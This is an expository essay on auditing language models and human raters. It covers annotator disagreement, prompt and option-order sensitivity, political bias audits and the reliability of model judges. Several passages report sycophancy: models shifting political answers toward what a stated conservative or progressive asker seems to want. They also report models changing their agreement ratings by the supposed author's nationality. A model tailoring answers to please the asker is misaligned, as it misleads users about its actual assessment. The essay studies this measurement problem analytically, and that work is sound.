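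*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, income, politics and other observable traits explained only a limited part of the variation between raters. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) tested whether a model predicts individual raters' judgments better when given their demographics. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reports that adding demographic information brings limited gains, and that identity matters more for socially charged tasks than for tasks such as judging whether two words are similar.

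Small differences between groups can still matter to a platform that makes millions of decisions, particularly if they all go in the same direction, but they predict individuals' judgments poorly. An auditor who wants to capture lasting differences should ask raters about their beliefs and experiences as well as their identity. The remaining variation can't all be attributed to values, because most of these studies didn't collect repeated ratings and so couldn't subtract raters' inconsistency.

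### Why clearer codebooks still raise agreement

None of this contradicts the evidence that clearer codebooks raise agreement, as in the study by Nakamura and colleagues. The studies gave different people different tasks:

| Study | What raters judged | Instructions | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues | Mostly political topics | A detailed codebook, rewritten for one study | Three doctoral students at Harvard |
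| Röttger and colleagues | Hateful posts | Own view, a short definition or detailed guidelines | 60 people in three random groups |
| Sap and colleagues | Offensive and racist posts | Own opinion | 641 Americans of varied race and politics |
| Aroyo and colleagues | Unsafe chatbot answers | Questions about 16 kinds of problem | 104 Americans of varied race, age and gender |
| Chen and Lee | Whether to remove a comment | Own opinion | 16,221 Americans |

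Three students with similar training who check text for a topic have few reasons to disagree other than unclear instructions, while hundreds of strangers who report what offends them have many. Each result is probably right for its own setting, but the studies can't show how much a clear rule would reduce disagreement over slurs among a diverse group of people.

The experiment by Röttger and colleagues comes closest to showing whether people disagree because the rules are unclear or because their opinions differ, since it randomly assigned raters different instructions. But raters who agree under detailed guidelines may still hold opinions as far apart as before, so their agreement is weak evidence that the original disagreement was a misunderstanding.

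### An experiment that would decide the matter

A better test would have a diverse pool judge the same items before and after someone clarifies the rule. For example, 200 raters, half of them lesbians, could judge 200 comments under a short ban on slurs. The researchers would also measure the raters' politics and their experience with the words. Two months later, a random half of each group would judge the comments again under the same short rule, and the rest would use a detailed rule with instructions for reclaimed slurs and unknown speakers. The raters who kept the short rule would serve as a control, so the researchers could separate the effect of the new rule from the effect of practice.

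Suppose that in the second round, pairs of raters disagree on 38% of comments under the short rule and 15% under the detailed one. Suppose also that raters who kept the short rule reversed their own earlier verdict on 10% of comments. Two people with identical views would disagree about 10% of the time just because both are inconsistent. So of the 38 percentage points, about 10 come from inconsistency and 23 from the unclear rule. The remaining 5 come from lasting differences between raters or gaps in the detailed rule. This split is approximate because a clearer rule might also make people more consistent. A third round under the detailed rule could test this.

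Every rater should also answer a second question, whether they would remove the comment if the decision were theirs. If raters agree on what the detailed rule requires but are as divided as before on this second question, the rule has settled how to moderate the comment without changing what people think of it. The researchers should compare lesbians with other raters on both questions, because overall agreement could rise while the gap between the groups stays the same.

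They could also test whether the text or the rule is unclear by showing some raters the poster's profile. If raters agree about the march comment once they know that a lesbian wrote it about her friends, their disagreement was mostly about who was speaking. If they still disagree when they have both the profile and the detailed rule, rewriting the rule further is unlikely to help.

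## Whether a model's answers show a stable judgment

Most comparisons between models and people assume that a model would act on the positions it gives in a questionnaire. Suppose an auditor asks a model whether platforms should remove reclaimed slurs, the model answers "no", and the auditor records the model as tolerant. The same model might still remove a comment containing a reclaimed slur when it works as a moderator.

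People's questionnaire answers predict some of what they do. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same is true of eight open models. They gave each model standard questionnaires about values and personality, then measured how likely it was to write various replies to real users' questions. Earlier research had linked these replies to particular values and traits. Two questionnaires about the same values ranked a model's values in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between the questionnaires and the replies was only about 0.3. People's questionnaire profiles, by contrast, did predict which replies they identified with.

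Part of the reason is that questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure, so a model can recognise the value in question and give the approved answer each time. When Song and colleagues rewrote the items to hide their purpose, the models' answers became less consistent. The study scored prepared replies instead of free writing, so the gap could be larger or smaller in real conversations. But *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) also gives reason to doubt such answers, because other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own did (0.35 against 0.24). It also notes that earlier research is mixed, with stated values predicting behaviour in some settings.

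### Option order and labels

A model may pick an option because of its position or letter, which casts doubt on a well-known comparison of moral judgments. The Moral Machine experiment asked people whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025), bin Ahmad and Takemoto gave 52 models such scenarios and required them to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". They used the conjoint method to estimate how much each of nine attributes, such as age or the number of people, affected the choice.

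Versions of GPT-4 came closest to human preferences, and larger open models came closer than smaller ones. Many models had the same preferences as people, but stronger ones. People were about 60 percentage points more likely to spare humans than pets, while GPT-4 was over 90 points more likely to.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined an earlier study by Takemoto that used the same method on four models. They replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" and left the scenarios unchanged. Almost all of Llama 2 7B's preferences reversed. With the new labels, the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer.

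The scenarios were unbalanced, so a model that always picked the same label appeared to have preferences when it should have shown none. Where the two groups differed in size, "Case 1" spared the larger group 75% of the time, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would seem to favor saving more lives. It would also seem to prefer pets to humans because of the same kind of imbalance.

Oh and Demberg then balanced the scenarios and tried 16 formulations of the prompt on four open models. The largest, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer under all 16 in only 12.6% of scenarios. They conclude that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in such dilemmas, but their results for individual attributes are more encouraging. When they compared three formulations at a time on scenarios that differed in a single attribute, Llama 3.1 70B changed its answer in 16% of choices between humans and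 pets, 22% between more and fewer lives, and 70% between men and women. Random guessing would produce changes in 75%. So this model had a fairly stable preference for saving humans and larger groups, but almost no stable preference between men and women.

The comparison of 52 models kept the earlier method and labels, so the same objection probably applies to it. The objection matters most for small models, which were the most likely to choose an option by its label. Some of the apparent moral improvement in larger models may simply come from responding to the content of the options.

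These effects have become smaller in newer models, though not in all. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that for 82.7% of item-model pairs, the model gave the same answer in all 33 draws, even though the option order varied. Listing an option first made models only 2.1 percentage points more likely to choose it. The exception was GPT-5 mini, where option order shifted some answers by up to 23 points.

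### Forced choice and refusals

A question with two options can also produce a position that the model wouldn't take in an open-ended answer. Llama 2 responded to some of the car scenarios that it couldn't choose because people died in both cases. Oh and Demberg consider this a good response in principle, but they had to exclude it from the analysis as invalid. The reported preferences therefore describe only the scenarios in which the model chose an option.

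Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested how much a model's neutrality depends on its task. They gave five models questions that divide people, from moral dilemmas to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. When the models answered directly, they could agree, disagree or call the matter debatable, and they often called it debatable. When the same models judged an argument for each side, they could declare a tie but usually picked a winner. They were neutral less often when judging than when answering directly, by 79 to 96 percentage points on controversial questions and 34 to 69 points on moral dilemmas.

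The balanced answers were partly due to the prompt, which offered neutrality as an option. In a trial without that option, GPT-4o often took a side in its direct answers too.

Judging is also a different task from answering. A judge with no opinion on live music can still find one argument better written, and the transcripts show that the models weighed reasoning and presentation. But argument quality doesn't fully explain the verdicts, because Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8–11% of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62–65%, whichever model had written the arguments. A developer therefore can't assume that a chatbot with balanced answers will grade other models' political answers evenly.

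Neutrality is also not always the right answer. Radharapu and colleagues point out that people may disagree about which questions lack a consensus, and that developers may want a model to take a stand on some questions without one.

### Wording

American judges sometimes decide cases by asking how an ordinary speaker would understand a word. Federal judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether models are reliable enough for this. They asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss in each of 138 insurance scenarios. About 30 people had already judged each scenario.

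Each model answered nine versions of every question. One version asked "yes or no", another "no or yes", and others added a negation or offered lettered options. The verdict was the same in all nine versions for only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of scenario and model. Some versions contained double negatives that would confuse people too. But even without the four most troublesome versions, models gave the same verdict in all five remaining versions in only a third of cases.

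GPT-4 came closest to people's judgments. With the plain yes/no question, its probabilities predicted the majority's verdict 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". Purushothama and colleagues argue that one error in six cases is too many for a court.

These results are weak evidence about current chatbots. Purushothama and colleagues mostly chose models with little training beyond predicting text, because some lawyers had argued that training on so much text makes models good guides to ordinary usage. The people in the original study also answered only one version of the question, so nobody knows how often their answers would have changed with a different version.

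In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), restructuring the clauses of a prompt shifted a model's labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, but swapping in synonyms made no clear difference. Some changes in a model's answers also reflect the difficulty of the item. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the codebook study described earlier, several models' answers varied more between prompts on texts that the human coders had disagreed about. Switching verdicts on an obvious threat is therefore a more serious problem than switching on the march comment, which a model may do because the case is close.

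### Who seems to be asking

Models also adapt to the person asking, a tendency called sycophancy. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested how far this affects audits of political bias. In April 2026 they collected 30,990 responses from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1.

The questions came from three instruments: the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from Pew's Political Typology quiz, and 1,540 questions from the Pew polls used to build OpinionQA. For the poll questions, Törnberg and Schimmel used the Wasserstein distance to determine whether a model's answer was closer to those of Democrats or Republicans.

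All six models leaned left on all three instruments when given no information about the asker. They were closer to Democrats on 57–63% of the poll questions, and on 70–77% of the 500 questions that most divided the parties. Törnberg and Schimmel then asked these 500 questions again with one sentence added before each, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

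In a follow-up on the 30 most partisan questions, each model was asked which option the asker wanted to hear, then asked for its own answer. The table shows both results.

| Asker | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats (range across six models) | Replies that the asker wanted the Democratic answer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
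| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative sentence cut the share closer to Democrats by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. The progressive sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points. On the Political Compass Test, the conservative sentence moved every model except GPT-4o to the right of centre.

Törnberg and Schimmel attribute the difference to a ceiling effect. The default answers are already close to what a progressive asker would want, so the models have little room to move further left. As evidence, they report that models whose default answers leaned further left moved further right for the conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80) and less far left for the progressive one (−0.79). They argue that if training had made the models resist conservative views, the most left-leaning models should have moved right the least.

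The explanation is plausible, but these correlations are weaker evidence than they look. They come from six models, and a model that starts further left has to shift more to reach the same conservative answers.

The sentence might also have acted as an instruction to write what a conservative would say, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributed. But introducing the asker as a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation also moved the answers to the right, though by less, and that introduction is harder to read as an instruction.

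The follow-up is difficult to interpret. Törnberg and Schimmel take the 75% as a sign that an ordinary audit prompt already implies an asker who wants a left-leaning answer. But each model reported the asker's wishes and its own view in the same reply, so its report of the asker's wishes may reflect its own view. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the asker, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the models placed this person at 3.9, near the middle. That fits poorly with the idea that the models tailored their answers to a left-wing academic.

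### What this means for the default lean

The default lean appeared on all three instruments, so the study doesn't show that it is an illusion. It appeared even on the Political Compass Test, where a model that agreed with everything would score to the right because 36 statements are right-wing and 20 are left-wing. Törnberg and Schimmel also don't claim that the lean would disappear under a neutral prompt, which they consider hard to define.

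They also tried three askers with no stated politics: an ordinary American, a student doing civics homework and a retiree. On the 30 most partisan questions, each moved the answers less than a tenth as much as the conservative did. The default score is therefore probably a fair description of what a model tells people who don't reveal their politics, but it is a bad guide to what the model tells someone who says they are a conservative.

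Most users probably don't state their politics. In the pre-election test of ChatGPT on people's own accounts, the only clues to a user's politics were in earlier conversations, and the answers moved only slightly towards the user's party. The two studies measured different things, but the contrast suggests that an explicit label has a much stronger effect than the hints in ordinary use.

### Averages that hide single topics

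The average of a model's answers can mislead even if each answer is stable. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with 1,327 members of Congress, 16 Supreme Court justices and 60,000 voters. The models voted on the same bills and cases and answered the same survey questions. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* (2025), covered 31 models.

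A model's position depended on its role. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models when it voted on bills as a member of Congress, and among the most liberal when it answered as a voter. Positions also varied by topic. Mistral Large was liberal on health care, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing, so a single score would not accurately describe its answers on any of these topics.

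Aldahoul and colleagues argue that models seem moderate overall because strongly partisan positions on different topics cancel out. The voter survey only partly supports this. About half of the models' positions on single issues were to the left of the average strong Democrat, while about 3% were to the right of the average strong Republican. Most of the extreme positions were therefore on the left, and every model's overall score was on the Democratic side.

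These answers were fairly robust to wording. When Aldahoul and colleagues rephrased the instruction to answer as a voter, the average kappa between a model's old and new answers was about 0.7. For a model that supports and opposes equally often, that means about 15% of its answers changed. Asking the models to answer "as an LLM" changed their answers more, because several then refused to take positions.

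The lean also appeared outside surveys, in a weaker form. Aldahoul and colleagues took 883 political questions that people had asked ChatGPT and put them to five other models. A panel of three model judges classified 64–80% of the new answers as neutral. Among the rest, liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones for every model, and the gap ranged from 7% of all answers (Grok 4.1 Fast) to nearly 24% (Mistral Large 3). The judges often disagreed (average kappa 0.38), so the direction is more reliable than the exact figures. For these models, the survey answers were a reasonable guide to the direction of the lean in conversation, but made it look much more pervasive than it was.

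### A profile instead of a score

The remedy is to report how a model's answers vary across realistic askers and formats. For political questions, an auditor could include askers who reveal nothing about themselves, askers from each party, and askers whose politics show only in earlier messages. Each would pose the question both as an ordinary request and as a multiple-choice item with the options in different orders. The auditor would then report the typical answer, how much answers vary from it, and how often the model refuses. This could distinguish a model that gives everyone the same answer from one that tells each side what it wants to hear, even if their average answers are the same.

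With 500 questions, four askers, two option orders, three wordings and two repeats, the auditor needs 24,000 answers per model instead of 500. *GYROval* (2026) notes that rotating the options through every position multiplies the number of answers by the number of options, so a five-option question needs five times as many. Using every possible order would take 120 times as many answers as using a single order.

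Auditors can save money by drawing a random combination of asker, order and wording for each question, as in a conjoint design. They still have to decide which askers are realistic and how much weight to give each, which requires information about real users that companies rarely publish. A buyer who wants to rank models also gets a table instead of a single number.

Survey researchers have long known that people's answers also depend on who asks and how, and *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) reviews evidence that people don't always act as they say they would. So a model whose answers change isn't necessarily less stable than a person. The fair comparison is between the sizes of the changes. If a conservative interviewer lowers people's support for a gun law by 5 points and a model's by 30, the model is six times as sensitive.

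Auditors have few figures on how much people's answers shift when a question is presented differently. According to *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), order effects in human surveys are generally modest, whereas reversing the answer scale shifted a small model's average answers by about a fifth of the scale. Oh and Demberg cite a 2024 study by Tjuatja and colleagues in which typos changed models' survey answers, although people are known to ignore them. Törnberg and Schimmel didn't run their experiment on people, so nobody knows how unusual a shift of 28 to 62 points is. An auditor would have to give people the same questions with the same range of askers to find out, which would cost far more than collecting the extra answers from the models.

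## Whether language models can replace the human judges

Human judges are the slowest and most expensive part of an audit. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had 10,007 Americans make 180,126 assessments of political answers. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) collected 192,000 ratings from four models without recruiting human judges.

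The original argument for model judges was that they save labor. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early paper on the practice, pointed out that human preferences are laborious to collect and that a simple program can't grade open-ended answers. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that developers now evaluate models continuously during training, that human ratings arrive too slowly for this, and that disagreement among raters makes results hard to reproduce. In the codebook tests by Nakamura and colleagues, models applied written instructions about as well as people did.

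Model judges may agree with one another because they share the same error. Suppose five models all treat "dyke" as an insult, whoever uses it, and so all flag the march comment. An auditor may conclude from the unanimous vote that the comment is clearly hateful, even though all five models made the same mistake.

### Why consistency is not validity

Anthropic's even-handedness test uses a model to judge whether answers to two opposing political requests are equally helpful. To check the grader, Anthropic had other models grade a sample of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders in a similar evaluation agreed with one another 85% of the time.

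The models' higher agreement is hard to interpret because most pairs were even-handed, which makes chance agreement common. Anthropic reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 for the two Claude models and 0.55 for Sonnet and GPT-5. Sonnet and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, so a kappa of 0.55 implies that chance alone would have produced about 82% agreement. Anthropic gives no kappa for the human graders. If they called 70% of their pairs even-handed, their 85% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.64, higher than that of Sonnet and GPT-5.

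Even if the models really were more consistent than people, that wouldn't show that they measure bias better, because they could be making the same mistakes. Consistency is still necessary, since a grader that keeps changing its verdict can't measure anything well. To decide whether a model can replace a person, an auditor needs to know how often the model agrees with people, but Anthropic's figures compare only models with models and people with people.

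In *AI's Political Architecture*, Andrew Hall objects to using language models as judges. A model whose training gave it a political bias may not be able to detect that bias, much as partisans rarely think of themselves as biased. Hall also reports that models' grades often differ from how Americans perceive the same answers. Even if the grades were accurate, Hall doubts that the public would trust companies that grade their own models.

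Using GPT-5 as a second grader partly answers the complaint about self-grading, because OpenAI has no obvious reason to favour Claude. A second grader doesn't help if both companies' models share a bias. How much Hall's point about perceptions matters depends on what the test is for. Someone who thinks readers should decide what counts as slanted will see the divergence between readers and the grader as the grader's failure. Someone who cares about equal treatment could reply that the readers are wrong, but would then need other evidence that the grader is right.

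### A test of 42 judges

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether models that agree with each other also tend to agree with people. They studied 42 judges, made up of 15 models and 27 versions of those models that they had retrained, adjusted or given examples. The judges graded chatbot answers from two benchmarks in Indian languages. One covers medical advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The other covers health, finance and everyday life in eight languages, and three people independently rated each of its 1,182 answers.

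The second benchmark is more informative because it allows comparisons between individual people as well as between models. Five of the models graded it: DeepSeek R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows the average correlation between two judges' scores.

| Criterion | Two models | Two people | A model and a person | Model–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
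| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Made-up content | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Fulfilling the task | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

On the first two criteria, which Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective, the models agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other. The models agreed with one another about as much as people did, so an auditor who looked only at that agreement would have thought the models as good as a human panel. On the third criterion, where a judge can check an answer against the stated requirements, most of the gap between model-human and human-human agreement disappeared.

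The medical benchmark gave a worse result. When judges picked the better of two answers, the kappa was 0.445 between models but 0.128 between models and people. The dataset merges its human raters into one pool, so their agreement with each other can't be measured, and disagreement among them may partly explain the low kappa between models and people.

### Scores as arrows

Mukherjee and colleagues describe the same gap using angles, which separate two faults a judge can have. Suppose a person scores three comments 2, 4 and 6. The differences from the average are −2, 0 and +2, which define an arrow in three-dimensional space. A model that scores the comments 1, 2 and 3 has an arrow of −1, 0 and +1, which points in the same direction but is half as long. The model's scores show the same relative differences between comments but use less of the scale.

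Now suppose another model scores them 3, 0 and 3. Its arrow is +1, −2 and +1, at a right angle to the person's. The auditor can't use this model's scores to predict the person's, even by stretching the scale. An angle of 0° means that two judges have the same pattern of scores, and 90° means that their patterns are unrelated. The cosine of the angle is the correlation.

The researchers measured these angles against the matched reference described earlier. Without it, the models would have appeared to beat people at judging whether an answer fulfilled its task.

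They also tested whether averaging several models would bring the scores closer to people's:

| Criterion | One model | Average of two | Average of five | Projected limit | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 75.4° | 71.2° | 67.6° | 66.5° | 64.4° |
| Made-up content | 73.1° | 69.1° | 65.5° | 64.6° | 63.8° |
| Fulfilling the task | 60.7° | 55.5° | 51.2° | 50.0° | 56.4° |

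Averaging reduced the angle because it cancels errors specific to individual models. But each extra model helped less than the one before, and on the two subjective criteria the average of even an unlimited number of similar models would remain further from people's scores than one person is. Averaging can't cancel errors that all the models share. The comparison also favours the models, since it sets an average of several models against one person.

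On made-up content, however, the projected limit misses the human figure by less than one degree. That projection comes from only five models, so a projection from a slightly different set might reach the human level. The evidence for a lasting gap is stronger on acceptable language.

Retraining had a similar limit. On the medical benchmark, it lengthened the arrows of three open models from about a third of the human spread to slightly above it, but the average angle stayed between 87° and 88°. Showing one 24-billion-parameter model some human-rated answers worked better, and raised its correlation with human scores to 0.184, compared with 0.123 for GPT-5.5, though both are still low.

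The study gives good reason to check a panel of models against people before trusting it. It is weaker evidence that models generally do well on checkable questions and badly on subjective ones, because it includes only one checkable criterion. Whether an answer contains made-up content also seems fairly checkable, yet the models judged it poorly. The difference between model–model and model–person correlations also varied by language. It was 0.227 in Bengali and almost zero in Telugu.

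### Nine votes worth two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether using models from different companies solves the problem. The study used nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' main task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had judged each item, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it differed from their most common answer.

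The usual argument for a panel is that independent judges make different mistakes, so the majority is right more often than any one of them. The less independent the mistakes are, the fewer votes the panel is really worth. Kohli calculates this from the average correlation between two judges' errors, which was 0.391:

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

The nine models would count as nine votes if their correlation were 0, and as one vote if it were 1. At 0.391, even a thousand models would count as about 2.6 votes.

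All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and a predicted 94% for independent judges with the same individual error rates. On a second dataset, the panel (77.7%) did clearly worse than its best member (84.2%).

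Models from the same company made only slightly more similar errors than models from different companies, and the pair with the most similar errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, which reduced the panel to 1.9 effective votes. Kohli also gave the more accurate models more weight, but this barely helped.

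Ambiguous items explain little of this. If people split almost evenly on an item, the scoring could penalize a model for siding with the minority, which isn't necessarily a mistake. But the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Kohli estimates that a panel of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. The estimate is based on ten labels drawn at random for each item, which treats raters as interchangeable. Ten people with similar training might share more of their errors, so the human advantage is less certain than the weakness of the model panel.

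### When the judge knows who wrote the text

Different models can also react the same way to information that should be irrelevant. Germani and Spitale had OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral write 4,800 statements on 24 topics, such as lockdowns, health care and Taiwan's sovereignty. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement, from 0 to 100%, once with no author named and once for each of nine supposed authors.

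When no author was named, the models' average agreement with the statements was usually above 90%, whichever model had written them. Germani and Spitale conclude that the models are politically much more alike than talk of "woke" or "pro-Chinese" AI suggests. The statements may also have been easy to agree with, because models tend to write moderate prose. On Taiwan, where the statements were less moderate, DeepSeek's average agreement with Grok's statements was only 56%.

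All four models agreed less with the statements when the researchers attributed them to "a person from China". The drop was largest for DeepSeek, itself a Chinese model, at 6 percentage points overall and 24 points on international politics. DeepSeek rated its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwanese independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Grok's agreement with a statement in favour of public health care also fell, from 95% to 0%, when the researchers attributed it to an American.

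In these cases the models seem to have judged whether the opinion suited its supposed author instead of whether it was good. Germani and Spitale think this comes from learned associations between nationality and government policy rather than hostility to Chinese people, though they accept that later training could have produced it. They had no human raters, so the experiment can't show whether people would have reacted less strongly.

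The auditor should hide the author's identity unless the rule makes it relevant. A moderator applying an exemption for reclaimed slurs needs to know who is speaking, but a grader assessing an argument about Taiwan doesn't.

*AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's summary of the study, recommends running each evaluation with and without the source, or checking the results with a second model. The first suggestion is better because all four models shifted in the same direction, so a second model would probably have had the same bias as the first.

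### How the choice of model changes a conclusion

Models don't share all their mistakes, so a study's results can depend on which model it uses. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested three small open models on Twitter posts and found that they did not all err in the same direction. One of them, Zephyr, labeled 73% of offensive posts harmless but wrongly flagged only 3% of harmless ones. A researcher who used Zephyr to measure offensive language would find far too little of it.

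An overall accuracy score won't reveal how much such errors matter. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, show this with a simulated study of whether a new antibiotic causes allergic reactions. The true effect is 1.0, and three imaginary judges decide from patients' notes who had a reaction:

- The first makes random errors and is right 85% of the time. The estimated effect is 0.62.
- The second is right 94% of the time but misses a quarter of the reactions among patients on the new drug and almost none among the others. The estimate is 0.37.
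- The third is also right 94% of the time but mostly misses reactions among patients on the old drug. The estimate is 1.43.

The least accurate judge gives the best estimate because its errors don't depend on which drug the patient took. A model that flags reclaimed slurs could bias a study of hate speech because its errors would be concentrated in places like lesbian forums. It could make those forums look more hateful than others even if it labeled about 95% of all comments correctly.

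Yang and Wang then repeated two published studies with eight models in place of the human judges. The first was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 American schoolchildren, in which trained people scored the children's essays. With the human scores, the programme's effect on social studies essays was 0.44. All eight models' scores also showed that the programme worked, but the effect was smaller, between 0.19 and 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores, at 0.73, did not produce the estimate closest to 0.44.

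The second study was about economic news on Russian state television. Using labels from crowdworkers, its researchers had found that the channel linked Russian officials to good news more often than to bad. Some of the eight models reproduced this result, but two reversed it. One of the models that reversed it disagreed with one that reproduced it on half of the news items.

The human labels can also be wrong, particularly those from crowdworkers, so a different estimate from the original doesn't prove that a model was wrong. But two models that lead to opposite conclusions from the same broadcasts can't both be right. Yang and Wang recommend that researchers choose their model before they see the results and then repeat the analysis with several others. This would show whether a conclusion depends on the choice of model, but it wouldn't reveal an error that all the models share.

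### Using disagreement to direct human review

*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) suggests, as Nakamura and colleagues do, sending people the items on which models disagree. It studies public comments on proposed American regulations. Agencies have to read and answer these comments, and some now use models to sort them.

The study used 1,260 comments on a rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept federal food assistance. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, recorded whether each comment supported the rule and what its main argument was. On the first task, their average accuracies were 93–96% on 150 comments that people had labelled. They differed a great deal on the second task, where GPT-5.4 found an average of 237 different themes and Mistral Medium found 137. An official who read Mistral's summary would have seen a less varied public debate,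 and could not have known this from the accuracy scores.

Part of the difference probably arises because two models can give the same argument different names. Najera and colleagues also had the models choose from 17 categories that experts had written. The deepest disagreements disappeared, but the researchers argue that the categories only hid them, because a comment that makes several arguments had to fit into one category.

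They propose sorting comments by how the models disagree. All four models may choose the same theme, they may split between two, or they may choose three or four themes or disagree about whether the comment supports the rule. People then concentrate on the comments that divide the models. When the researchers tried this on 40 comments, a human annotator first labelled each one alone and then saw the models' labels. The annotator's revised labels often contained ideas that none of the models had suggested. This result comes from one annotator, so it only suggests that a person who reviews these comments does more than pick the best of the models' answers.

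Kohli's data suggest how well such a method could work. The nine models disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, and their majority was wrong on about 37% of these. They were unanimous on the other 319 and wrong on 9% of them. A person who reviewed only the disputed items would therefore see roughly 250 of the panel's 280 errors, or 90%, after reading 68% of the items.

That is clearly better than reviewing items at random, but it would miss the other 29 errors because every model made them. An auditor should therefore also send people a random sample of the unanimous items.

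### Correcting a model with a human sample

An auditor who only wants to know how common something is can use many model labels and a few human ones. Suppose a model labels 10,000 comments and flags 30% of them as hateful. The auditor draws 500 at random and has people judge them. On those 500, the model flags 32% and people flag 26%, so the model flags 6 percentage points too many by the human standard. The auditor subtracts this from the overall figure:

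corrected estimate = 30% − (32% − 26%) = 24%

The human sample alone would have given 26%. The correction lowers this to 24% because the model flagged more comments in the sample than in the full set, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too many hateful ones by chance. Yang and Wang cite work from 2023 and 2024 that developed such corrections, and recommend that human coders calibrate models in a similar way.

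The value of the model's labels depends on how often the model agrees with people. Suppose both flag 110 of the 500 comments, the model alone flags 50, and people alone flag 20. The corrected estimate then has a margin of error of about 3.2 percentage points, compared with 3.7 for the human sample alone. To reach 3.2 points without the model, the auditor would need people to judge about 690 comments, so the 10,000 model labels save about 190 human labels.

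*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach, based on how often the judge flags items it should flag and how often it flags items it shouldn't. In the example, these rates are 85% (110 of 130) and 14% (50 of 370), and a simple version of the calculation gives 23%. The method can also use different rates for different kinds of material, which would help if the model were accurate on ordinary insults but poor on reclaimed slurs.

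Both corrections need a sample that represents the whole collection, or weights that make up for an uneven one. People should also judge the comments without seeing the model's labels. For *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark about public comments on regulations, one of the researchers checked a sample of model labels and upheld 97 of the 102 that could be decided. But the researcher saw each label first and may have accepted some that an independent reader would not have chosen. The paper calls this a verification check, not a blind re-annotation.

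The correction also applies only to the total. It shows that the model flags too many comments but not which ones it flags wrongly, so a platform can't use it to decide whether to keep the march comment.

### Which people, and how many

The corrected figure is still an estimate of what particular people would say. Suppose the auditor gives the same 500 comments to a panel of lesbians, who flag 18% instead of 26%. The model's labels haven't changed, but the corrected figure falls from 24% to 30% − (32% − 18%) = 16%. Neither figure is a statistical mistake. They estimate the judgments of different people, and labelling another million comments with the model wouldn't show whose judgments the auditor ought to estimate.

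There is also a limit to how many human labels a model can save. Kohli reports that Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved in 2025 that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the human or other trusted data needed by more than half. An evaluation that needs 1,000 human labels would still need at least 500, however many labels the judge adds. This seriously restricts a company testing its strongest model, because the company may have no stronger one to use as the judge.

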